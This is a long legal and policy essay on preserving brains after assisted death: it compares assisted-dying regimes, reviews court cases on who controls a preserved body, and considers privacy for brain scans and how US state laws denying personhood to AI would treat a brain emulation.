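Conventional cryonics is much harder to reconcile with the transplant rules than fixation is. Procaccio's panel ruled out restoring blood flow to the brain after a declaration of death, but cryonics teams deliberately restart oxygenated circulation to the brain, usually with mechanical chest compressions, to keep the cells viable while the body cools. They include an anaesthetic partly to prevent any return of consciousness.

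A critic could still argue that the fixative kills the donor, because some brain cells are alive when it arrives. By the same reasoning, removing the heart kills an organ donor. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but no country that permits donation after circulatory death can accept it without also accepting that its surgeons kill donors.

### Six assisted-dying regimes compared

Fixation needs a quick and predictable death, a patient who may lawfully be there, and rules that let somebody pay for the work. No country or state in the table offers all of these without difficulty.

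| | Who gives the drug | Terminal illness required? | Residency | Profit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | The patient | Yes, six months | Open to non-residents | Firms may charge for related services, but no contract may influence the request | 15 days between spoken requests, with exceptions; the drug often takes about an hour |
| California | The patient | Yes, six months | State residents only | Much as in Oregon | 48 hours between spoken requests; the drug is as slow as in Oregon |
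| Canada | Usually a doctor or nurse practitioner | No | People eligible for public health care | Assessors may take only their normal fees | No fixed wait if death is foreseeable, otherwise at least 90 days; injection works in minutes |
| Netherlands | Usually a doctor | No, but suffering must be unbearable and hopeless | No formal rule, but the doctor must know the case well | Ordinary medical fees; only doctors may help | No fixed wait; injection works in minutes |
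| Belgium | A doctor | No, but suffering must be unbearable and the condition incurable | No formal rule | Ordinary medical fees; only doctors may help | One month if death is not near; injection works in minutes |
| Switzerland | The patient | No | Open to foreigners | Helping from selfish motives is a crime | No statutory wait; a drip works in minutes |

Canadian federal law also allows patients to take the drug themselves, but Quebec does not, according to *Understanding the Factors Explaining the Growing Use of Medical Assistance in Dying*. Quebec's rule would suit a preservation team, because every assisted death there is by injection.

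On paper, Belgium looks best for preserving the brain. A doctor gives the injection, the patient need not be dying, and foreigners are not formally excluded. But a foreign client would need Belgian doctors willing to examine the request properly and a hospital willing to host the surgery. In Oregon, a private firm can set up near where the patient dies without conducting the assisted death itself, but the drug used there is slower.

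Removing the terminal-illness requirement would change who volunteers. Two of the eight Dutch patients in the study of home-start donations had psychiatric disorders and were between 30 and 40. People of that age tend to have healthier arteries than most of Oregon's patients, so their brains might be easier to perfuse. They may also have decades left to live. A firm that recruited such people would face far stronger objections than one that preserved people with weeks to live, even where both deaths are lawful.

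Swiss law forbids a doctor to give a lethal injection, but a patient may open the valve of a drip that somebody else has set up. Death could then be as quick as by injection and still legally be a suicide. However, Swiss authorities investigate every assisted suicide as an unnatural death, and the brain would deteriorate during the investigation unless they did most of the work in advance, as the Dutch do.

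### The Swiss rule on selfish motives

Under Article 115 of the Swiss Criminal Code, anyone who, from selfish motives, incites or assists a suicide faces up to five years in prison. Someone who helps without a selfish motive commits no offence under the article, which is why Swiss right-to-die associations can operate. They charge fees to cover their costs. In 2018 a court acquitted Ludwig Minelli, the founder of Dignitas, of profiting from assisted suicides, so a substantial fee does not by itself prove a selfish motive.

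A preservation company would be much more exposed to prosecution. If Nectome arranged the death in Switzerland as well as the preservation, a prosecutor could cite the company's large profit margin on each full-price client as evidence of a financial motive.

If the company left the death entirely to an association and started work only after the declaration of death, it would have a good argument that it had not assisted the suicide. But a salesperson who encouraged a client to choose an assisted death over a natural one might still be covered by the word "incites". Referral fees would be legally risky for both the company and the association, since the association would also gain from each death.

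Refunds would ease the pressure on clients, but a company that gives them earns its money only when a client dies by assisted suicide, which makes its motive look worse under Swiss law. A company that kept the payment in every case would have less to gain from the death but would put more pressure on the client.

A nonprofit that charged only enough to cover its costs would avoid most of this. It could still pay salaries, as the associations do. Investors who expected a return would have to invest elsewhere or earn it from a later step, such as scanning, done in another country. No Swiss court seems to have ruled on preservation after an assisted suicide, so the first organisation to try it would want a prosecutor's written opinion before accepting a client.

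### Where the analogy fails

By the time an organ donor enters hospital for the injection, the transplant system has usually chosen the recipients, who are already ill and may die without the organs. Hospitals free an operating theatre and prosecutors release the body at once because donation helps these patients. The only person brain preservation might help is the donor, and nobody has shown that it will.

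Transplant teams also find out whether they succeeded. The people who received kidneys and lungs from the woman in Victoria were recovering well at their routine check-ups. A team that chemically preserves a brain can examine the tissue under a microscope but cannot test whether an emulation would work, so poor practice could go unnoticed for decades.

The safeguards don't transfer neatly either. In organ donation, doctors separate consent to donate from consent to die because someone else's need could influence the donor's decision to die. In preservation, the influence comes from the client's own hope of living again, which reordering the consents can't remove. A rule against mentioning preservation before the death is approved would be impossible to follow when clients sign up years ahead. An independent doctor would instead have to ask whether the client would still want to die if preservation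 were certain to fail.

Money is another difference. Wiebe and colleagues would stop a directed donation, in which the donor names the recipient, if there were any sign of payment, whereas Nectome's client pays the company. Payment by the donor is less troubling than payment to the donor, because it cannot tempt a poor person to die for money. But it gives the company a financial interest in the death that a public transplant service does not have.

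Organ donation shows that surgery five minutes after an assisted death can be lawful, but a preservation firm cannot expect the same help from hospitals. A hospital that makes room for such surgery to save a stranger's life may reasonably refuse to do so for an experiment. None of this shows that preservation should be illegal. A competent adult who may lawfully die doesn't owe anyone their organs, and people may spend money on elaborate funerals that do no one any medical good.

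## Who controls a preserved brain and the scan made from it

After a donor's brain is preserved, somebody has to keep it, perhaps for decades, and then decide whether a laboratory may destroy it. No court seems to have ruled on a brain preserved for emulation. The closest rulings come from England, Iowa and France, where judges decided who controls the body of someone who wanted to be frozen. British Columbia has a statute on selling arrangements for freezing bodies.

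### A dying girl and her divided parents

The 14-year-old in the English case, known as JS, had not seen her father since 2008. Her mother supported her wish to be frozen, and her grandparents raised the £37,000 it would cost, about ten times the price of an average funeral. Her father opposed the plan, then accepted it, then set conditions. One was that he be allowed to view her body, which she did not want.

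In *Re JS (Disposal of Body)* (2016), Mr Justice Peter Jackson of the High Court of Justice started from an 1882 rule that a dead body is not property, so nobody can dispose of it by will. The executor, or an administrator if there is no will, may take possession of the body and must dispose of it properly. The dead person's wishes matter, perhaps a great deal, but they don't bind anyone. An adult can get around this by appointing an executor who agrees with their plans for the body. JS was too young to make a will, so both parents would have had an equal say.

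Jackson only removed that disadvantage, by making the mother sole administrator from the moment of JS's death and barring the father from interfering. English courts seldom decide such matters before a death, but he did so because preservation would be impossible unless it started immediately afterwards. JS died 11 days after the ruling.

Jackson did not order anyone to preserve her or rule on whether cryonics works or is right. He gave the hospital no instructions and said that another hospital or court might reach a different conclusion.

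The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of human tissue, had told Jackson that the Human Tissue Act 2004 did not cover the plan, and that it would probably ask for regulation if such cases became more common. Jackson himself called for regulation after the hospital complained about the volunteers, with little effect. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* records a request to add cryopreservation to draft regulations of 2018. The department answered that it had no plans to legislate, and no such law appears to have followed by December 2026.

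Mullock and Romanis expect English courts to support a person's clear and lasting wish about their remains. In a 2008 case, an uncle persuaded a judge that his dead nephew had wanted cremation, and won against the boy's mother. Mullock and Romanis also argue that preservation might turn human remains into property. English courts already treat body parts as property if someone has worked on them with skill, as with anatomical specimens, and hours of careful perfusion would seem to qualify. The preservation firm might then own the brain, which would protect it from relatives but could expose it to the firm's creditors.

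### A gift that outranks the family

Orville Richardson, a pharmacist in Iowa, paid Alcor $53,500 in 2004 and signed documents leaving it his remains so that it could freeze his head. He later developed dementia, and a court put his brother and sister in charge of his affairs. They had already told him they would have nothing to do with his plan. He died in February 2009. They buried him two days later without telling Alcor, and in April they asked Alcor to return his money.

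Alcor sued for the body. It lost at first, but won on appeal in the Iowa Court of Appeals' *Alcor Life Extension Foundation v. Richardson* (2010), where the judges held that the siblings should have to sign the papers for an exhumation. They reasoned as follows:

1. Iowa has adopted the revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law on donating bodies and organs. It allows gifts to an "appropriate person for research", and Alcor qualified.
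2. The arrangement looked more like a purchase than a gift, since Richardson had paid for a service. But his documents called it a donation for research, and the Act allows reasonable payment for preserving a body part. Someone who adds money to a gift has not sold anything.
3. Only the donor can revoke an anatomical gift, and the recipient's rights come before everyone else's, including those of the next of kin.

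The second step is the weakest, and the judges suggested that the legislature clarify the law. The third step still holds in Iowa, according to the Organ Donation Alliance's *Uniform Anatomical Gift Act (UAGA) & Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA)*, reviewed in July 2026. Oregon has adopted the same model law, so Nectome could make Alcor's argument there. An Oregon court would not have to follow the Iowa court's ruling, however.

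By the time Alcor won, Richardson's embalmed body had been buried for almost 15 months. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract* notes that Alcor had admitted the procedure would not work after so long. The judges still refused to call the case moot, because doing so would have required them to make "scientific and philosophical judgments". Such a delay would rule out emulation, since too little of the brain's structure would be left to scan. Even with the law on their side, donors need relatives who will call the preservation team promptly, or a team that is already present when they die.

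### Public order in France and sales in British Columbia

Raymond Martinot, a French doctor, had kept his wife's body in a freezer in the crypt of their château since 1984, and he wanted the same for himself. When he died in 2002, his son put him there too. No one in the family objected, but the prefect, the state's local representative, ordered the son to bury them both.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the order in January 2006. Its judgment appears in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire Décision n° 2024-1110 QPC du 31 octobre 2024* (2024). The judges accepted that Martinot's hope of revival was a conviction protected by the European Convention on Human Rights, but governments may restrict how people act on their convictions to protect public order and health. French law allows only burial or cremation, which the judges found proportionate.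 At the time, either normally had to take place within six days of a death in France. A decree of July 2024 extended the limit to 14 days.

Poirot-Mazères (2006), in *Toute entreprise d'immortalité est contraire à l'ordre public*, defends the outcome as the only one French law allowed. The family meant to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but the freezer broke down and they had to cremate both bodies in March 2006. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government also rejected the suggestion that burying the freezer could count as burial.

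People in France can lawfully leave their bodies to science, which might give an emulation project more legal freedom. In 1993 the Conseil d'État upheld a reprimand for a doctor who had experimented on a brain-dead patient. It held that an experiment on a dead person requires a properly established death, a recognised scientific need and consent. A laboratory ready to scan a brain could perhaps meet these conditions, but a firm planning to store one for 50 years would struggle to show a scientific need.

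Section 14 of British Columbia's *Cremation, Interment and Funeral Services Act* (2004) forbids anyone to sell or offer preservation by cryonics, irradiation or any other means "on the expectation of the resuscitation of human remains at a future time". An individual who breaks the rule risks a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison, and a company risks a fine of $100,000.

Keegan Macintosh and the Lifespan Society, a local group, challenged the rule in 2015. The province replied that it applied only to sellers who encouraged high expectations of revival, but would not promise to keep to this reading. A judge found the dispute academic because nobody had sold anything yet. The society therefore bought equipment and signed a contract with Macintosh so that a court would have a possible offence to consider.

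The case ended in 2018, shortly before trial, according to Macintosh and Wong's *Relief Against British Columbia Anti-Cryonics Law*. The regulator wrote that it did not consider the contract worth investigating or prosecuting, largely because Macintosh understood the science and its prospects. It also noted that the market was tiny and that nobody seemed to be targeting vulnerable people. The letter is not a general exemption, and section 14 remained in force in July 2026.

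A firm that sold preservation only for emulation could argue that section 14 does not apply, because emulation does not resuscitate remains. That argument fits the section's wording, but it would fail for a firm like Nectome that also offers the hope of biological revival.

| Place | Who objected | What the outcome turned on | What a brain donor can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | The father | Who had the right to arrange the disposal | Choose an executor who agrees with the plan |
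| Iowa | The brother and sister | A valid anatomical gift | A written gift for research outranks relatives |
| France | The state, although the family agreed | Public order and health | Long-term storage is unlawful even if every relative wants it |
| British Columbia | The province | What the seller leads the client to expect | The client's understanding may decide whether the sale is tolerated |

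### Does consent to storage cover destructive scanning?

A custodian has to keep a stored brain intact, but scanning destroys it. A donor's consent to scanning can be unclear, as it is in Richardson's documents. He gave his remains for "cryobiological and cryonic research", but he also signed an agreement whose stated goal was a possible return to life and health. A custodian who wanted to scan his brain could argue that research often consumes tissue, and a relative could answer that Richardson had paid for it to stay frozen.

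The purpose of the scan also matters, because Iowa law allows anatomical gifts only for transplantation, therapy, research or education. Making the first human emulation would surely count as research, but the thousandth, made by a company for profit, might not qualify unless a court accepted it as therapy for the donor.

English law has a similar boundary. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code E Research* (2023) lists storing tissue for research as an activity that needs a licence. According to the MRC Regulatory Support Centre's *Research and the Human Tissue Act 2004* (2019), such research includes studies of how the human body functions, a description that fits brain scanning well. So a firm may need no licence to store a brain in the hope of reviving the person, but would need one to store the same brain for study.

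Research on the dead also requires consent under the Act. The donor's own consent is enough, and relatives have no legal veto. If the donor left no decision, a representative they appointed can decide, or failing that, someone who was close to them when they died. After 70 years all of those people may be dead, leaving nobody to authorise the research.

The Act's consent rules do not apply to imported tissue. The Act would therefore let an English laboratory scan a brain from Oregon without proof that the donor had agreed, although the laboratory would still need a storage licence and the regulator recommends checking for consent. A donor who wants to prevent an unauthorised scan cannot rely on the law of the country where the scan takes place.

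### If the custodian fails or wants to move the brain

Cryonics organisations have lost bodies before. In the 1970s, nine bodies thawed at a cemetery in Chatsworth, California, after the group storing them ran out of money. In 2021, the former spouses who had run the Russian company KrioRus fought over its stored bodies, and police stopped a truck carrying some of them away.

Chemical fixation gives rescuers more time, because a fixed brain does not rot within days if the freezer stops, but someone still needs the legal right to collect it. The Iowa ruling gives the first recipient of a gift strong rights but does not settle who receives those rights if that recipient goes bankrupt. In England, if skilled preservation makes a brain property, a liquidator might have to treat it as an asset. It would fetch nothing at present, but if emulations became profitable, a well-preserved brain from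 a talented donor might be the firm's most valuable asset.

French legislators stopped the creation of private sites for storing ashes, partly because families would have no guarantee if the operator went bankrupt (AP-HP's *Ordonnance n° 2005-855 du 28 juillet 2005 relative aux opérations funéraires* (2005)). The same reasoning applies more strongly to brains, which must also be kept at a steady temperature. Nectome's plan for a separate nonprofit with its own fund would help, provided that the nonprofit held the legal rights to the brain as well as the freezer.

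Moving a brain abroad seems fairly easy where storage is lawful. In JS's case, American officials confirmed that they had no ban on bringing in remains for cryonic preservation, as long as the British funeral director and the American company complied with local, state and federal rules. Her family planned permanent storage, however, and permission to import remains for storage does not settle whether a laboratory may later slice them. A person living in France would do better to die in a country that allows storage, since French officials could otherwise demand burial or cremation within two weeks.

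Someone must also decide what to do with the leftover tissue. In British Columbia, anyone who receives donated remains for research must bury or cremate them within a reasonable time after finishing with them. The Act that requires this defines human remains as a dead body, so it's unclear whether it covers a single brain, and even less clear whether it covers a brain cut into millions of sections, each thinner than a bacterium.

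### The scan has less protection than the tissue

The scan will probably matter more than anything left of the brain, because it can be copied and may contain the donor's memories, but most privacy law does not cover it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, does not apply to the data of dead people, and British law defines personal data as information about a living individual. EU members can add their own rules. France lets people leave instructions about their data after death. Denmark protects people's data for ten years after death, which would be of little use to a donor whose brain is stored for fifty years.

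A donor's memories include other people, some of whom may still be alive when the brain is scanned. If software could read those memories, the GDPR might protect the donor's living daughter, for example, from what the scan reveals about her, even though it would not protect the donor.

Colorado and California both added "neural data" to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, defining it as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. A fixed brain has no activity to measure, and a connectome records only structure, so even a living person's connectome would fall outside the definition. Colorado's broader category of "biological data" does include the properties and composition of the nervous system, but only if someone uses or intends to use the data for identification. Building an emulation doesn't require that use, because the engineer already knows whose brain it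 is.

These laws would better protect recordings that a donor makes while alive to help calibrate the model, because a company covered by either law would have to treat them as sensitive. It is doubtful that any of this protection continues after death, since both laws give rights to consumers, who must be residents of the state.

The main American rule that protects the dead is in federal health-privacy law, which covers medical records for 50 years after death. But it applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, and a brain-scanning company would probably be none of these.

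Chile's Supreme Court has come closest to a useful principle, holding that a person who supplies data for one purpose has not agreed to its use for another, even if their name is removed. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, then bought an Emotiv headset, which records the brain's electrical signals. Emotiv, an American company, kept his recordings on its servers and reserved the right to use anonymised data for research. In August 2023 the court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that research needs its own express consent.

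This reasoning would require a donor's separate consent for storage, for scanning and for running the program. But Girardi was alive and could sue, and the amendment protects brain activity, so a Chilean court might not extend it to the wiring of a dead person's brain. Deletion would also be the wrong remedy for most donors. Deleting Girardi's recordings did him little harm because he still had his brain, but deleting the data from a destructive scan would destroy the only remaining record of the donor's brain.

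Whoever made the scan would have more rights over it than the donor. A company can keep the data as a trade secret, and in the European Union it may be able to claim a 15-year right over a database in which it has invested heavily. British law makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to analyse someone's DNA without consent, even when the tissue comes from a dead person. No country appears to have a similar offence for connectomes, though creating one would be a modest reform.

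### What a consent document would need

Donors have to fill these gaps themselves, and one signature will not be enough. An anatomical gift works best in Iowa, and a sympathetic executor in England. Someone must also be able to enforce the donor's wishes long after the estate has closed and the relatives have died. The most practical answer is probably a trust that holds the rights to the brain and the scan and has a paid enforcer who can appoint a successor. Many legal systems limit trusts that have no living beneficiary, so the donor would need to choose a state that allows a long one. The document should settle at least the following:

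- Who receives the brain, and for what purpose. A gift to a named organisation "for research, including destructive scanning" would have avoided much of the argument over Richardson's documents.
- When scanning may begin. A donor could require that the same method has first produced an animal emulation with a memory the living animal had learned, and could set a date after which the enforcer may relax this condition.
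- What anyone may do with the scan. Mapping the wiring, building a model and running it each need a separate yes or no, with a limit on copies and an instruction for failed attempts. The emulation's own rights are a different matter, because a donor cannot sign them away in advance with any confidence that a court would agree.
- Who takes over if the custodian fails. The donor should list at least two successors and say whether cremation is better than a sale to a stranger.
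- Where the brain and the data may go. A ban on certain countries should cover copies of the scan as well as the tissue.
- Who may see, sell or delete the data. The trust should own the scan, and nobody should be able to erase the last copy without the enforcer's approval.
- What happens to the leftover sections. A laboratory might keep some for checking errors and cremate the rest.
- What the donor understood. A recorded interview should show that they knew the scan would destroy the brain and might produce nothing, since it was Macintosh's grasp of the science that reassured the regulator in British Columbia.

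## State laws that deny personhood to AI, applied to an emulation

A consent document can specify what a custodian should do with a brain and its scan, but it can't make the running emulation a legal person. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho denied it to artificial intelligence in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. None of the four laws mentions brain emulation, so a judge would have to decide from their wording whether they cover it.

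### Does "artificial intelligence" include a copied brain?

| | Status | Operative words | Does it reach an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law | AI and "inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" | Probably, but the law defines neither term |
| North Dakota | Law | "Person" does not include "artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" | Probably, but only where the state code uses the word "person" |
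| Utah | Law | No governmental entity may "grant" personhood to AI or "recognize" it there | Very probably |
| Tennessee | Law | "Person" does not include "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | Yes |
| Ohio | Bill | AI is anything "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computation | Almost certainly |

Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status* leaves the most room for argument. "Artificial" could mean made by people, which would cover an emulation because engineers will have built it. It could also refer to where the intelligence came from, which might not cover an emulation because the donor's intelligence grew in a human brain. An emulation that won this argument would still have to show that it was not an "inanimate object", which is hard for something that runs on a rack of computers.

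Idaho's law says that AI shall not be "granted" personhood. An emulation's best argument there may be that it is the donor, has been a person since birth, and is asking a court only to acknowledge its personhood, not to grant it. Utah's law rules that argument out because it also forbids courts to "recognize" personhood in AI.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but does not define AI. A judge would probably borrow the definition in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which took effect on the same day and describes AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". An emulation runs on a machine and makes decisions. Utah also bans giving AI the more limited personhood that corporations have.

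North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* only excludes AI from the legal definition of "person". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly first considered a broader draft, which would have denied AI personhood "or any right personhood entails". Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, unlike the Idaho and Utah laws, the version that passed does not prohibit anyone from granting personhood. But an emulation that did not count as AI would still have to fit the definition, which covers individuals, organisations and governments. The state's *Other general definitions* defines an individual as a human being.

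Tennessee's wording clearly covers emulations, since an emulation is a software program. The bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker. LegiList, another tracker, shows that the original bill also defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", but legislators dropped those definitions before it passed.

Under the definition in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, whether an emulation counts as AI depends on the word "simulating". A lawyer could use Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation to argue that an emulation has human cognitive functions rather than simulating them. Few judges would read a statute that way, because in ordinary English a computer model of a brain is a simulation. The bill would also declare every AI system "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law, so evidence that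 an emulation could suffer would make no difference.

Ohio's bill was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and it will lapse unless it passes by the end of December 2026. A similar bill in Missouri died this year when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr, a legal information site. Another in Oklahoma passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but does not seem to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a schools act as one of the state's few AI rules.

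The legislators do not seem to have had emulations in mind. Liebman's account of the Idaho hearings mentions an orangutan, a robot brothel and a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself. The first Idaho draft denied personhood to all "animals", a word that arguably includes humans, and the sponsor had to add "nonhuman" within a week. Judges usually apply clear wording, such as Tennessee's, even to things the drafters never imagined, though a judge who wanted to exempt emulations could say that nobody had considered them.

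### What an emulation could not do

If the emulation is not a person, the donor's death has its usual effects. The marriage ends, the will takes effect, and the heirs inherit the donor's house. The emulation may remember buying the house, but it has no claim to it.

It could not sue to get the house back, either. Idaho placed its ban in the part of its code that covers who may be a party to a civil lawsuit. The law would treat an operator who deleted the emulation as disposing of software, though a stranger who deleted it might owe the operator compensation. The emulation could object to being copied but would have no legal right to prevent it. Any protection would have to come from someone else's property rights, such as those of a trust that owned the scan and had forbidden copying.

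The donor's contract with the operator might not help the emulation much. Marinotti and Lubin, in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, argue that Californian courts would enforce the standard terms a dying customer had accepted. A court can strike down such terms if they are harsh enough, but Marinotti and Lubin doubt that mistreating a non-person would qualify. They may be too pessimistic, because the customer was a person when they signed, and an executor could ask a court to judge the terms as of that day. However, the executor's job normally ends long before anyone could run the emulation.

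Marinotti and Lubin also expect the operator to own whatever an emulation writes or composes. A federal appeals court has since held that an AI system cannot be an "author" under the Copyright Act, a ruling Liebman cites. If courts treat an emulated novelist as AI, her next book might have no copyright. The operator could keep the manuscript secret, but once it published the book, anyone could copy it.

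State legislatures cannot decide what the federal Constitution means, so an emulation's supporters might sue in federal court. They would have little precedent to rely on. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that SeaWorld held five orcas in slavery, because the Thirteenth Amendment protects only persons. An emulation that talks and remembers a human childhood is a far more sympathetic claimant than an orca, but it would still have to prove that it was a person.

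The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged Utah's ban as vague and unconstitutional. Liebman reports that a trial judge dismissed the case that May because it was not a dispute fit for a court to decide. The judge did not rule on whether the law is valid.

### Ruth's trust

Suppose a donor, Ruth, dies in 2027 and leaves $1 million in a trust in Tennessee. The trustee must pay for storing and scanning her brain and running the emulation, then hand what is left "to me, on my revival". If revival proves impossible, the money goes to her grandchildren. Several American states let trusts last for centuries, so the trust could last through a long wait. If the fund grows at 3% a year after inflation and expenses, it will hold about $4.4 million in 2027 dollars after 50 years (1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 4.38).

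In 2077 an emulation of Ruth starts running in Tennessee. It remembers signing the trust and asks for the money. The trustee has to refuse, because a beneficiary must be able to hold property and, under the state's code, a software program is not a person. The grandchildren add that nobody has revived Ruth, since the scan destroyed her brain. They would probably win. They are the people most likely to speak up for the emulation, but they receive $4.4 million only if it is not Ruth.

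Ohio's bill assigns all assets "associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so the company running the emulation could argue that it now owns Ruth's fund. The bill's wording gives the company a case, though a court might answer that the trustee owns the fund and that the emulation has never had any legal connection with it.

Ruth could have drafted the trust better. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet's care, with a human to enforce the trust, and some allow trusts for other purposes on similar terms. A trust "to run and maintain any emulation made from my brain" would not require the emulation to own anything. The trustee could buy it computing time and faster hardware, but the emulation, like a pet, could not dismiss a trustee who ignored it.

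A company would give the emulation more influence. The bans do not affect corporate personhood, and North Dakota counts trusts and companies as organisations and therefore as persons. Ruth's trust could own a company that owned the computers, the scan and the emulation, with rules requiring its human managers to follow the emulation's instructions. Hoel and Aguirre report in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that Delaware is exploring a company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself, which would make the human managers unnecessary. Ohio's bill would block that by barring AI from serving as a director, manager "or similar role".

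The tree in Georgia shows the weakness of such arrangements. According to local legend, its owner deeded the tree to itself in 1832. Liebman notes that no court has ruled on the deed, and that the town simply respects it. Someone would challenge Ruth's title, whereas nobody stands to gain much by challenging the tree's title to the land within eight feet of its trunk.

### Four answers to what an emulation is

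| Position | Who gets Ruth's $4.4 million | What happens to her old debts and convictions | What happens if someone runs two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emulation is Ruth | The emulation | They return | Both claim to be her |
| It is a new person | The emulation, if the trust names "any emulation of my brain" | They ended with Ruth | There are two new people |
| It has an intermediate status | A trustee, who spends it on the emulation | They ended with Ruth | The law could limit the number |
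| It is property | The grandchildren | They ended with Ruth | The owner has two programs |

The case for continuity is that everything Ruth cared about preserving has survived, including her memories, character and plans. Courts already reverse the declaration of death for a missing sailor who returns after ten years, and he can often recover some of his property. But the sailor never died, whereas Ruth's clinician correctly declared her dead and the scan then destroyed her brain. Copying makes continuity even harder to defend. If two emulations are each the same person as Ruth, they must be the same person as each other, yet they can disagree, sign different contracts and sue each other. A court could recognise only the first emulation to run, but then Ruth's identity would depend on which computer started first.

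Treating the emulation as a new person avoids this. Nobody would have to reopen Ruth's estate, and two copies would be two people with the same past. The emulation would begin life as an adult with no property, spouse or criminal record. It would not be bound by Ruth's consent, so a firm could not use her signature to justify continuing an experiment that the emulation asked it to stop. Legislators would have to decide who pays to keep it running, perhaps by requiring whoever starts an emulation to support it for a minimum period, as parents must support a child. They would also have to change a basic assumption of private law, which *Forgotten Boundaries in Law* (Deibel and Deibel, 2025) describes as giving every human being personhood by virtue of being born.

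Muzyka considers an intermediate status, closer to that of livestock. An owner could put the emulation to work but could not harmfully alter it, and could dispose of it only in circumstances set by law. He thinks legislators could plausibly choose this, because lawyers tend to associate full personhood with having a body and human parents. What Liebman calls the bundle theory supports partial status. It treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights and duties, so an emulation could have some without the rest.

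States might be able to protect emulations even under the existing bans on AI personhood. During the Utah hearings, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to function without making it a person. By the same reasoning, Utah could forbid people to torture or delete emulations. But if the law stopped there, a being with Ruth's mind would have roughly the protections of a cow and could be put to work for someone else indefinitely.

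Unless the law changes, an emulation would be property by default. Supporters of this default can argue that a company paid for the program, that nobody can prove it feels anything, and that investors won't fund what they cannot own. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group that analysed Idaho's bill, counted the right to own and control technology among the most fundamental rights. But owning something has never been good evidence that it has no claims of its own. Selkälä and Rajavuori (2017), in *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood*, note that Roman law recognised slaves as human but not necessarily as persons, and that a slave could later become a person.

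They also discuss James Somerset, an enslaved man whose master brought him from America to England, where a court freed him in 1772. An emulation might likewise be property in Tennessee and a person in a state with different laws. But Somerset could leave his master's house once he was in England, while an emulation can go only where somebody sends its data. Sending a copy would also leave the original in Tennessee.

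New personhood fits existing law best of the four, because it needs no theory of survival and can handle copies, but it requires some confidence that an emulation is conscious. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose personhood for AI, say that natural personhood requires a unified conscious subject that endures over time, and they argue that the architecture of current AI systems makes consciousness unlikely. Their argument from architecture is weaker against a program that reproduces the causal workings of a human brain. Their worry about "swarm-like" systems still applies, because an operator could run a thousand copies of Ruth for an afternoon and then delete them. An unsure legislature could start with a few protections and leave full personhood for later, though Hoel and Aguirre would call that a slippery slope.

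### Votes, punishments and inheritances for copies

Even a legislature that accepted emulations as people would have trouble giving them the vote. If every copy could vote, 20 rounds of doubling would turn one voter into more than a million. Liebman raises the same concern about artificial minds in general, which companies or governments could create in huge numbers to swing an election. An 18-year waiting period after copying would stop anyone from doing this just before an election, but an owner could still make the copies 18 years ahead. Making all copies of one donor share a single vote would protect other voters, but it would leave a copy who had lived independently for 30 years with almost no say.

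Punishment depends on when the copy was made. If an emulation commits fraud on Tuesday, a copy made on Monday is innocent, but one made on Wednesday remembers the fraud and has the same character and motives as the original. Punishing both the original and the Wednesday copy imposes two sentences for one crime, while punishing only one lets the other go free, which might be why the emulation made the copy. An emulation could also save a copy, commit the crime, arrange its own deletion and have someone restart the saved version, which would not remember the crime. A court could treat the plan as the offence if the emulation formed it before saving the copy.

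Inheritance is easier. Suppose an aunt leaves her estate equally to her niece and nephew, and the niece is an emulation who has since had nine copies made. If each of the ten counts as a niece, the nephew's share falls from a half to one-eleventh. When an heir dies before the person leaving the estate, the law already lets the heir's children divide the heir's share. Under the same rule, the ten emulations would divide the niece's half and the nephew would keep his.

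### Do the reasons for the bans apply?

Legislators most often say they want to keep people responsible for what their machines do. Thad Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told News From The States that courts must say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's, said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) that AI should not "replace human responsibility". Members of both parties share the concern. In Idaho and Utah, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bans and Democrats 34 to 3 against, but *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democrat is behind Kentucky's new proposal.

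For ordinary AI this is a good reason. If a chatbot were a person with no assets, its maker could blame it for an accident and the victim would collect nothing. A firm could try the same with emulations by setting them up as independent contractors with no assets. But a law could prevent this without denying emulations personhood. Employees are people, and their employers are still liable for harm they cause at work. A law could make operators liable in the same way for harm their emulations cause, or require operators to buy insurance.

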